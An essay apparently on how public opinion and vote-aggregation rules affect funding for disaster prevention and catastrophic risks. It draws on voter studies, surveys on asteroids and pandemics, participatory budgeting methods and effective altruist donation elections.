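*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined whether voters reward a president's party for spending on disasters such as floods, storms and earthquakes. It combined federal spending records, estimates of disaster damage and presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 for American counties. Relief spending was mostly direct payments to victims, such as farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood defenses and earthquake planning.

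In simplified form, they estimated

vote share = *a* × relief + *b* × preparedness + *c* × damage + *d* × previous vote share + county effect + year effect.

Vote share is the percentage of votes won by the president's party. The spending and damage terms are logarithms of dollars per person over the three years before the election. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes national swings, so the method tests whether a county votes more heavily than usual for the president's party after receiving more money than usual.

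Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. They repeated the analysis five times, leaving out a different election each time, and the estimate for preparedness never differed significantly from zero.

Yet 1 per cent more spending on preparedness was associated with about 0.11 per cent less damage later, after allowing for relief spending and previous damage. The government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, and disasters did $16.5 billion of damage. An extra 1 per cent would therefore cost about $2 million and prevent about $17 million of damage. Healy and Malhotra themselves calculated that each dollar brought more than $7 of benefit within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

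Allowing for the usual margin of error, the rough calculation above gives a return of about $2 to $16 for each dollar spent. The figures describe disasters that happen somewhere in the country every year, so they don't show the return on preparing for a catastrophe that has never happened. Still, even a return of about $2 would make preparedness a good investment.

The government nevertheless spent nearly 16 times as much on relief, and the gap grew. The table gives spending per person over the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars.

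| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

Healy and Malhotra attribute the drop before 2004 to the government's new focus on terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Including a large programme of grants to fire departments, most of it related to terrorism, would raise the last preparedness figure to $3.55. A frightening new danger seems to have crowded out preparation for older ones, even though total preparedness spending rose.

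Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave another reason for the emphasis on relief. After the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics had attacked the government mainly for failing to help victims, so officials who wanted to avoid similar criticism had more reason to improve relief than to prevent damage.

### Do voters really dislike prevention?

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters were interested only in relief. But when Gilens, Mendelberg and Short later asked 2,932 Americans directly, for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), 69 per cent said the government should put prevention before relief, and 20 per cent preferred relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrusted the government also chose prevention.

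People seemed to have thought about their answers. Gilens and colleagues had them read arguments for one kind of spending, either prevention or relief, say whether it should have priority, and then do the same for the other kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, support averaged 0.80 for prevention and 0.61 for relief among people who had read only the arguments in favor of that kind. Among those who had read both sets, support for each fell by a similar amount, to 0.72 and 0.55. People also rewarded imaginary governors more for prevention than for relief.

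Other surveys had similar results. In one by Bechtel and Mannino, cited by Gilens and colleagues, people divided $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median share for preparedness was 48 per cent. In Healy and Malhotra's data, preparedness received about 6 per cent of what the federal government spent on the two. In a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, people who saw what their state spent thought it should spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief, so their answers may partly reflect a general wish for more spending.

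Both sets of findings could be right if people value prevention but notice it too little for it to affect their votes for president. A voter may want her government to prevent floods but never learn that it has strengthened a levee. If the levee holds, she won't see the flood it prevented, and the president who funded the levee may have left office. A relief check arrives soon after a disaster, while reporters are still covering it, and she knows who sent the check. Healy and Malhotra suggested some of these explanations.

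Voters seem able to judge preparedness once a disaster has drawn attention to it. After a severe flood in a large American city, most people in one survey thought government policy had made their neighborhood either better or worse prepared, and these opinions affected support for the mayor. Ballot measures let people vote on prevention directly, without a disaster first drawing attention to it. Gilens and colleagues found that measures to fund or promote disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

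That is decent evidence that voters will accept prevention, but not that they are especially keen on it, since officials and campaigners choose which measures to put on the ballot. The surveys also have a weakness. Gilens and colleagues described prevention as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster", which makes it sound certain to work, whereas a real proposal might cost a great deal and make a disaster only slightly less likely.

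Politicians may also misread their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of the study by Anderson and her colleagues, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. If they believe that, they have little reason to advertise their work on prevention, and voters will keep hearing mostly about relief. Better polling might change this without giving the public any new power.

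### Why asteroids do well

Hardly anyone has suffered from an asteroid. In the best-known recent case, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. If people always neglected disasters they had never experienced, we would expect watching for asteroids to be unpopular.

Pew Research Center (2023) asked 10,329 American adults that spring to rate nine of NASA's activities, and monitoring asteroids ranked first. Anchorage Daily News' *Poll* (2023) reported that 60 per cent called it a top priority, compared with 12 per cent for returning astronauts to the Moon and 11 per cent for sending them to Mars. Monitoring the climate came second.

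A Pew survey of 2,541 adults five years earlier had a similar result. Monitoring the climate and monitoring asteroids were the top two priorities, and a return to the Moon came last, according to Axios' *By the numbers* (2018). Climate was then narrowly ahead of asteroids. *Pew Poll* (2023), an article on the site SpacePolicyOnline, suggests that asteroids may have moved up partly because of NASA's DART mission, which deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit.

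People can easily picture an asteroid impact, because they know what happened to the dinosaurs and may have seen a film about one. The remedy is just as easy to understand. Astronomers find the asteroid and, if necessary, a spacecraft pushes it off course. This doesn't require anyone to give up a car or a job, and no industry campaigns against it.

The comparison also favored asteroids. Pew asked about NASA's priorities, not the country's, and a trip to the Moon offers most people little practical benefit. People could also call several missions top priorities, and they might still refuse to move money from hospitals to telescopes. The surveys show that the public will put a low-probability risk ahead of a more glamorous use of the same agency's time. This finding is narrow, but it bears directly on how a fund with a fixed purpose would divide its money.

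Officials had the opposite preference. In 2018 the White House wanted to send astronauts back to the Moon, the mission the public ranked last, and it was still one of NASA's main goals in 2023. In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90 per cent of nearby asteroids at least 140 meters across, and the agency missed that deadline by a wide margin. More public influence over NASA's priorities would probably have helped the asteroid search.

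Some of the difference may be justified. Astronomers have already found most of the asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe, so the remaining risk is smaller than it was. Officials may also value the Moon for science or for competition with China. Still, this does not look like a case of specialists defending work on an unlikely catastrophe against a short-sighted public.

The surveys also show how much opinion can change. Global warming ranked last of 15 hazards in the mid-1980s, but by 2018 monitoring the climate was Americans' top priority for NASA. The questions were too different to measure the change exactly, but Allen's prediction that familiarity would increase concern looks right. The change took decades, though, and greenhouse gases kept accumulating in the meantime.

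### Preparing for pandemics

Pandemic preparedness was a neglected subject before Covid-19, though the public seems to have already supported it. Gilens and colleagues report strong support for preventing both natural and public health disasters before Covid-19, at its height, and in 2023, after people had become less preoccupied with it.

In 2021, they asked about pandemics. Even among Trump voters, Republicans, and people who distrusted the government or experts, majorities said that the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like Covid-19 and should put pandemic prevention before relief. These groups were less enthusiastic about preventing pandemics than disasters in general. People can also easily say after a disaster that the government should have prepared for it, so these answers are weaker evidence than a willingness to pay before one happens.

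Governments did not keep preparing for pandemics. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States distributed tens of millions of respirator masks from its emergency stockpile, and it had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never funded most of it. In August 2025 the health department canceled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects, which used the technology behind two of the main Covid-19 vaccines.

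The timing fits the usual explanation, that officials lose interest once the public does. But the surveys suggest that the public stopped paying attention without changing its mind. A politician could cut preparedness and expect few people to notice, even if people would have opposed the cut when polled.

Public opinion might also have made some preparation harder. Vaccines and restrictions on daily life became bitter political issues, so people who agree on prevention may disagree about almost every measure to achieve it. Gilens and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by asking about prevention in general, and they acknowledge that support for particular measures can vary greatly. Their results are therefore a better guide to how the public would divide a budget between prevention and relief than to whether it would approve a particular plan.

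### What agencies do without public pressure

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, found little sign that US agencies would work on catastrophic risks if the public left them alone. Some of the models behind the government's estimate of the damage from carbon emissions left out extreme warming. More than two years into a pandemic that had killed an estimated 22 million people, no agency had published a regulatory cost-benefit assessment that tried to put a value on reducing the harm from pandemics. Courts had let agencies treat some small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

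The way agencies choose their work helps explain this. About a third of their regulations carry out explicit instructions from Congress, and most of the rest are routine updates to existing rules. A danger that has never happened has no rule to update. The White House can put it on an agency's agenda, but Phillips-Robins thinks presidents have surprisingly little formal influence over what agencies work on day to day.

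He proposes that the president order agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work. He hopes that publishing the reports would attract attention from Congress and create outside political pressure. His remedy for neglect by specialists therefore relies partly on the public, whereas Sunstein's plan would shield officials from public fear.

However, agencies are never completely free of public influence. Phillips-Robins, like Wiener, suspects that leaders neglect distant disasters partly because preventing them brings little reward. If legislators expect voters not to care, they won't instruct an agency to act, and the public is then partly responsible for the agency's neglect. The American record can't be used to separate the public's influence from officials' own choices. That would require studying a government without elections or an agency with its own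 income.

Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, was funding work on pandemics years before Covid-19, with no public pressure or law requiring it. This supports leaving some money under the control of people with unusual convictions. The case for public input is also therefore stronger for government agencies, which have often neglected tail risks anyway, than for a foundation that exists partly to fund work on them. Donors can also neglect dangers that don't interest them.

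### Which hazards get overlooked?

Global warming in the 1980s and asteroids today are both remote dangers with few identifiable victims and no obvious villain, yet global warming came last on the public's list and asteroids came first. Having somebody to blame therefore isn't essential, although it helped make toxic waste a national issue. The danger from asteroids is easy to explain, and the remedy costs most people almost nothing. Most people in the 1980s had never heard about global warming, and those who had would have found the remedy harder to picture.

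But public support for dealing with a hazard also has to be turned into funding. Toxic waste cleanup had angry residents, photographs of leaking drums, and a law that obliged the government to act. Disaster relief has recipients who know what they received. Preparedness has no such advantages, so it can be popular in every survey and still get less money than relief. Hazards that people have never heard of are at a further disadvantage, because nobody asks the public about them.

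The two problems call for different kinds of public input. Information can help with a danger that people don't know about, as it eventually did with global warming. When people already approve of prevention but don't notice whether it happens, they need a direct vote on it, or a budget that officials can't quietly cut. Preventing an engineered pandemic probably involves the second problem. People can easily imagine such a pandemic and would have someone to blame, but much of the work of preventing it is disease monitoring and laboratory inspection, and the public can't see when that work succeeds.

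## Can the way public views are combined protect tail risks?

A direct vote on prevention still needs an aggregation rule, a method for turning many people's views into one ranking or budget. The same ballots can result in a tail risk being ranked first or getting no funding, depending on the rule.

### One electorate, several results

Suppose 100 people vote on what a fund for AI risks should work on, and each names a first and a second choice. The votes are invented, but as in real opinion, many people worry about extinction and few put it first.

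| Topic | First choices | Second choices | In a voter's top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 17 | 47 |
| Privacy | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Extinction | 12 | 50 | 62 |

If the fund pays for the two topics with the most first choices, jobs and misinformation get all the money and extinction gets none. If it divides the money in proportion to first choices, extinction gets 12 per cent. If it counts each voter's top two choices, extinction comes first with 62 votes.

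None of these rules is neutral. Counting only first choices ignores the 50 people who ranked extinction second, while counting both choices equally treats a mild preference like a strong one. If a first choice earned two points and a second choice one, extinction would come third with 74 points, behind jobs (98) and misinformation (77).

Ranked-choice voting would not protect extinction risk here. The organizers eliminate the option with the fewest first choices, transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices, and repeat. They would eliminate extinction in the first round, so its 50 second choices would never count.

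### How cities and donors count votes

Most cities that let residents divide part of a budget, including Warsaw, use a majority-style rule. The city funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out, skipping any project that costs more than what is left. This allows a narrow majority to control the whole budget. Democracy Technologies (2023) gives an example in which 51 per cent of voters choose climate projects and 49 per cent choose community projects, and the climate projects use up all the money.

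The Method of Equal Shares prevents this by first dividing the budget equally among the voters. A project can win only if its supporters have enough money left to pay for it. The count starts with the project that has the most votes and splits its cost equally among its supporters. Someone who has spent most of her share has less influence over later projects. Cities usually need an extra step to spend any money left over.

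In the invented example, a fund of $100,000 would give each voter $1,000. If people could vote only for their first choice, the 12 who chose extinction would control $12,000. They could fund a $10,000 project by paying about $833 each, but could not afford a $15,000 one. If people could vote for both their choices, the $15,000 project would have 62 supporters and cost them about $242 each. The number of choices each voter can make can therefore matter as much as how the votes are counted.

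The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use the method, in April 2023, to allocate 1 million zlotys. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, an analysis of the vote, found that far fewer voters had no influence on the result than under the usual rule. Two months later, Aarau in Switzerland used the method to allocate 50,000 francs. It funded 17 projects, while the majority-style rule would have funded 7. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) found that the winning projects represented more of the city's neighborhoods and a wider range of preferences.

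Aarau gave each voter 10 points to divide among at least three projects, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*. A similar requirement would help any cause that many people rank second. But the city told residents that cheaper projects would need fewer votes to win, and the method can choose several small projects over one popular, expensive one. That suits playgrounds better than disease monitoring, which may need one large program to work at all.

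Quadratic funding combines people's donations with a sponsor's matching money. Each project's share of the match is proportional to

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²,

where each *c* is one person's donation. If 100 people give a project $1 each, its weight is 100² = 10,000. If one person gives it $100, its weight is only 100. The formula therefore rewards broad support, and it can be harsh on a small group. If each of the 100 voters gave $1 to their first choice, extinction would receive

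12² / (40² + 30² + 18² + 12²) = 144 / 2,968 ≈ 4.9 per cent

of the match, less than half its share of first choices. If they split the dollar equally between their top two, it would receive about 37 per cent, more than any other topic.

Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, used this formula to divide a $100,000 matching pool among effective altruist community projects. It gave participants $100 to $800 each to donate, with more for those who had been active in the movement. About 340 people took part, according to Manifund's *EA Community Choice* (2024). The round mostly covered projects such as local groups, conferences and podcasts, so it shows little about how people rank causes. Manifund also suggested that people give according to how much value they had already got from a project. This is a poor way to fund prevention, because people can't identify which catastrophes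 a project has prevented.

The formula is also easy to abuse. Someone who divides $100 among 100 fake accounts raises a project's weight a hundredfold, so organizers have to check identities. Some also limit how much one project can win. In October 2025, Giveth, a donation platform that uses cryptocurrency, ran a round in which 328 donors gave $6,918, and their donations helped determine how a pool of about $100,000 was split among 23 projects. No project could receive more than 15 per cent of the pool. Such a cap stops one favorite from crowding out everything else, but it would also limit funding for work on a tail risk that the public did want to support.

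### What effective altruists chose

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum have held several "donation elections", in which they give to a shared fund and vote on which organizations receive it. Many of them know the arguments about existential risk well, yet no organization devoted mainly to that risk was among the three winners in 2023, 2024 or 2025.

The table compares their choices with those of large funders. The election results come from *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) and Tremlett's *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (2025). Moore's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and a wider network of related organizations gave. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) covers the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which specializes in catastrophic risks. Figures are percentages, and most of those for funders are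 rough.

| Who decided | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Global health | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum voters, 2023 (points before eliminations) | 22 | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| Forum voters, 2023 (money) | 0 | 31 | 0 | 69 |
| Forum voters, 2024 (money) | 0 | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| Forum voters, 2025 (money) | 0 | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 50 | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Network without Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, 2025 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
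| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 94 | – | – | 6 |

Voters were more interested in catastrophic risks than the zeros suggest. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, initially had the second-most points of 24 candidates. But the organizers eliminated the weakest candidates one at a time and transferred their supporters' points, and the fund was the last one eliminated, leaving three winners. If the $34,856 had been divided in proportion to the original points, work on catastrophic risks would have received about $7,700, or 22 per cent. Moore estimates that the whole network gave a similar share of its money, roughly 20 per cent, to such work in 2024.

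Pause AI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, had a different problem in the 2024 vote. It received 43 first choices, more than two of the winners, Shrimp Welfare Project (36) and Rethink Priorities (32). But more people ranked those two somewhere on their ballots (260 and 249, compared with 166 for Pause AI US). One reader who examined the ballots noticed that Pause AI US had the most last places among the 44 people who ranked every candidate. It had committed supporters but fewer people who would accept it as an alternative, whereas extinction in the invented example is a common second choice that few people put first. Counting second choices would protect concern about extinction in that example but might hurt Pause AI US, so no single rule protects tail risks in every electorate.

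Some voters were also deciding where a little extra money would help most, given what large funders already paid for. In 2023, several said they worked on one cause, such as existential risk, but wanted to donate to another. One thought that projects to reduce catastrophic risks weren't short of money. Another voted for poverty and animal charities, expecting many others to choose longtermist ones. These voters might have divided a foundation's whole budget quite differently.

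The voters were few and self-selected, with 341 people in 2023, 485 in 2024 and 314 in 2025. According to the EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)*, people needed a Forum account older than the announcement to vote in 2025, and organizations had to write a post to qualify. The rules also allowed tactical voting, as *Donation Election 2025* (2025) explains, so a ballot might not show a voter's true ranking. Regular readers of a forum about effective charity are a poor guide to what a random sample of the public would choose.

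The large funders are hardly more representative of the public. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, about 65,000 times as much as that year's donation election. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), just over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, one married couple's foundation. The elections therefore compare one unusual group with another, so they are better evidence about counting rules than about what would happen if funders let the public decide.

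### Reserving a share

A fund can limit crowding out by reserving part of its budget for tail risks before the vote. If it reserves a share *r*, and voters give tail risks a share *p* of the rest, tail risks receive

*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*.

Suppose voters would give extinction 12 per cent, as in the proportional version of the example. A 20 per cent reserve would raise its total to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.12 = 29.6 per cent. But voters who know about the reserve may decide that extinction is already covered and support something else, as some Forum users seem to have done. If they all did this, extinction would get only the reserved 20 per cent. If the reserve were 10 per cent, extinction would get less than the 12 per cent it would have received with no reserve.

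In *Participatory Budgeting*, Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues reanalyzed city voting data and found that a proportional rule often removes the need to divide projects into fixed categories or districts. This suggests that a fund may not need a reserve for a tail risk that a reasonable number of voters already care about. But proportional rules protect only people who vote, which future generations can't do, and people won't vote for work on a danger they have never heard of. A reserve could pay for research on supervolcanoes even if no voter had thought of them.

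One objection to a reserve is that the public was invited to decide how much tail risks matter compared with everything else, and a reserve decides part of that before anyone votes. If specialists set aside half the money, citizens choose only how to spend the other half. In the forum debate about Cremer and Kemp's paper, the critic with the doctorate said that setting an assembly's aims in advance seemed undemocratic. Another participant replied that every assembly needs a question to start from, and that assemblies on climate and abortion had been given one.

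That reply shows that some limits are normal, but not that this one is fair. Telling an assembly to discuss climate change leaves it free to recommend doing very little, whereas a reserve fixes part of the answer. A better reply is that the public could set the reserve itself. An assembly could hear the evidence, choose what share to reserve for the next five years, and leave the rest to yearly votes. The reserve would then protect the public's considered view when public attention lapsed. For example, money reserved in the spring of 2023 would not have shrunk when concern about AI extinction faded.

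The assembly might choose a reserve of zero, and a funder who wouldn't accept that result shouldn't ask it to decide. A private foundation whose donors gave money to prevent catastrophes would be more honest if it announced the reserve as a condition and invited the public to decide the rest. Governments have less excuse for setting the reserve themselves because they spend everyone's money. Either way, the reserve needs a review date, which might have ended the National Institutes of Health's reserve for AIDS sooner.

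### Public values, specialists' projects

Another option is to let the public decide what a fund should care about and let specialists choose the projects. Philosophers of science have considered a similar division, because scientists also make value judgments, such as how much evidence to require before announcing a danger.

Cairns, in *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem*, describes two main ways to involve the public in scientists' value judgments. Andrew Schroeder takes a majoritarian approach, in which scientists rely on the values most common among the public, which he thinks they could often find in existing surveys. Zeynep Pamuk prefers deliberation. In her "science courts", a representative jury of citizens would question experts who argue for different answers, then discuss the question and reach its own view. Either approach could take up a lot of scientists' time if it applied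 to every value judgment, since these arise at every stage of research.

Cairns therefore proposes that the public control only some of them. The example is the World Health Organization's response to swine flu. In 2003 the WHO had described a flu pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". In May 2009 it dropped that condition, and in June it declared swine flu a pandemic, although the disease turned out to be mild in most cases. The director-general made the decision in private, with advice from a committee of 15. The assembly of member states met that May but did not discuss the definition.

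Cairns distinguishes "ontic risk", the risk of defining a category badly, from "inductive risk", the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion from evidence. Deciding whether a pandemic has to be severe involves ontic risk, while judging how a virus is spreading involves inductive risk. Defining a category is like writing a law, which judges then apply to each case. If the public controls the definition, it already has some control over the decisions that apply it, so experts don't have to consult the public about each one.

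Cairns writes about science, not budgets, but a fund could divide its decisions similarly. Citizens would decide what counts as a catastrophe and how much future generations matter, and specialists would estimate the odds and choose projects. Defining catastrophe involves a real choice, as Cremer and Kemp's objection to Bostrom's definition shows. California's legislature made a comparable choice when it decided how much harm would make an AI risk catastrophic.

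This division largely answers Manheim's worry about neglected causes, because specialists would still be free to fund obscure projects. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a group of students who wanted to run a summer programme in AI safety. The programme became MATS, which now trains cohorts of around 100 people, and over 80 per cent of its alumni reportedly work full-time on AI safety and security. A public vote in 2019 would have been very unlikely to choose the students. However, this example comes from the foundation's letter about its own record, where it would be expected to feature grants that succeeded.

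Schroeder's approach would work badly for extinction. When scientists can't accommodate everyone's values, he would have them favor the more common values, so a minority could lose all its influence, as under majority-style budgeting. The majority's view is also hard to identify, since answers about extinction can depend on whether a survey mentions the long-term future. A jury with time to think would give a fund better guidance. *The ‘Better Argument’ in Legitimate Risk Governance*, a chapter on disaster policy, also favors deliberation, arguing that discussion can reduce the influence of distorted perceptions of risk and that leaving such decisions to experts is both impractical and hard to reconcile with political legitimacy.

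Values and facts are harder to separate for existential risks than for flu, because doctors can count flu cases but nobody can observe the probability that AI will cause extinction. A specialist who puts it at 5 per cent will recommend a very different budget from one who puts it at 0.05 per cent, even if both fully accept the public's values. Citizens would therefore need to see the range of estimates and the reasons for them, and have some say in which experts give advice.

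### Putting part of the budget to a vote

A funder can also limit the damage from a bad public decision by letting people control only part of its money. Suppose it spends $100 million a year, half of it on tail risks, and cuts every programme by a tenth so that the public can decide how to spend $10 million. If the public spent nothing on tail risks, work on them would lose $5 million, or 10 per cent of its funding. Under full public control, it could lose all $50 million.

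Cities already put small sums to a public vote. The votes listed in *Election Results*, which used the Method of Equal Shares, covered budgets from 50,000 francs to about a million zlotys. Cremer also wanted effective altruists to start with small pots of money. But a vote over a small sum gives the public little power, which weakens the claim that the public consents to the funder's priorities. People may also treat the money as a supplement and give it to whatever the funder neglects, as some Forum voters did. A funder could check for this by asking the same people how they would divide the entire budget.

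A partial vote would also let the funder test the critic's prediction that an assembly would cut funding for tail risks. The funder could give the same applications to its own staff and to a random sample of citizens who had spent a week with experts, then compare the choices each group made before seeing the other's. The critic opposed trying an assembly with Open Philanthropy's money because of what the money could otherwise achieve, but much less would be lost if only a tenth of the budget were at stake.
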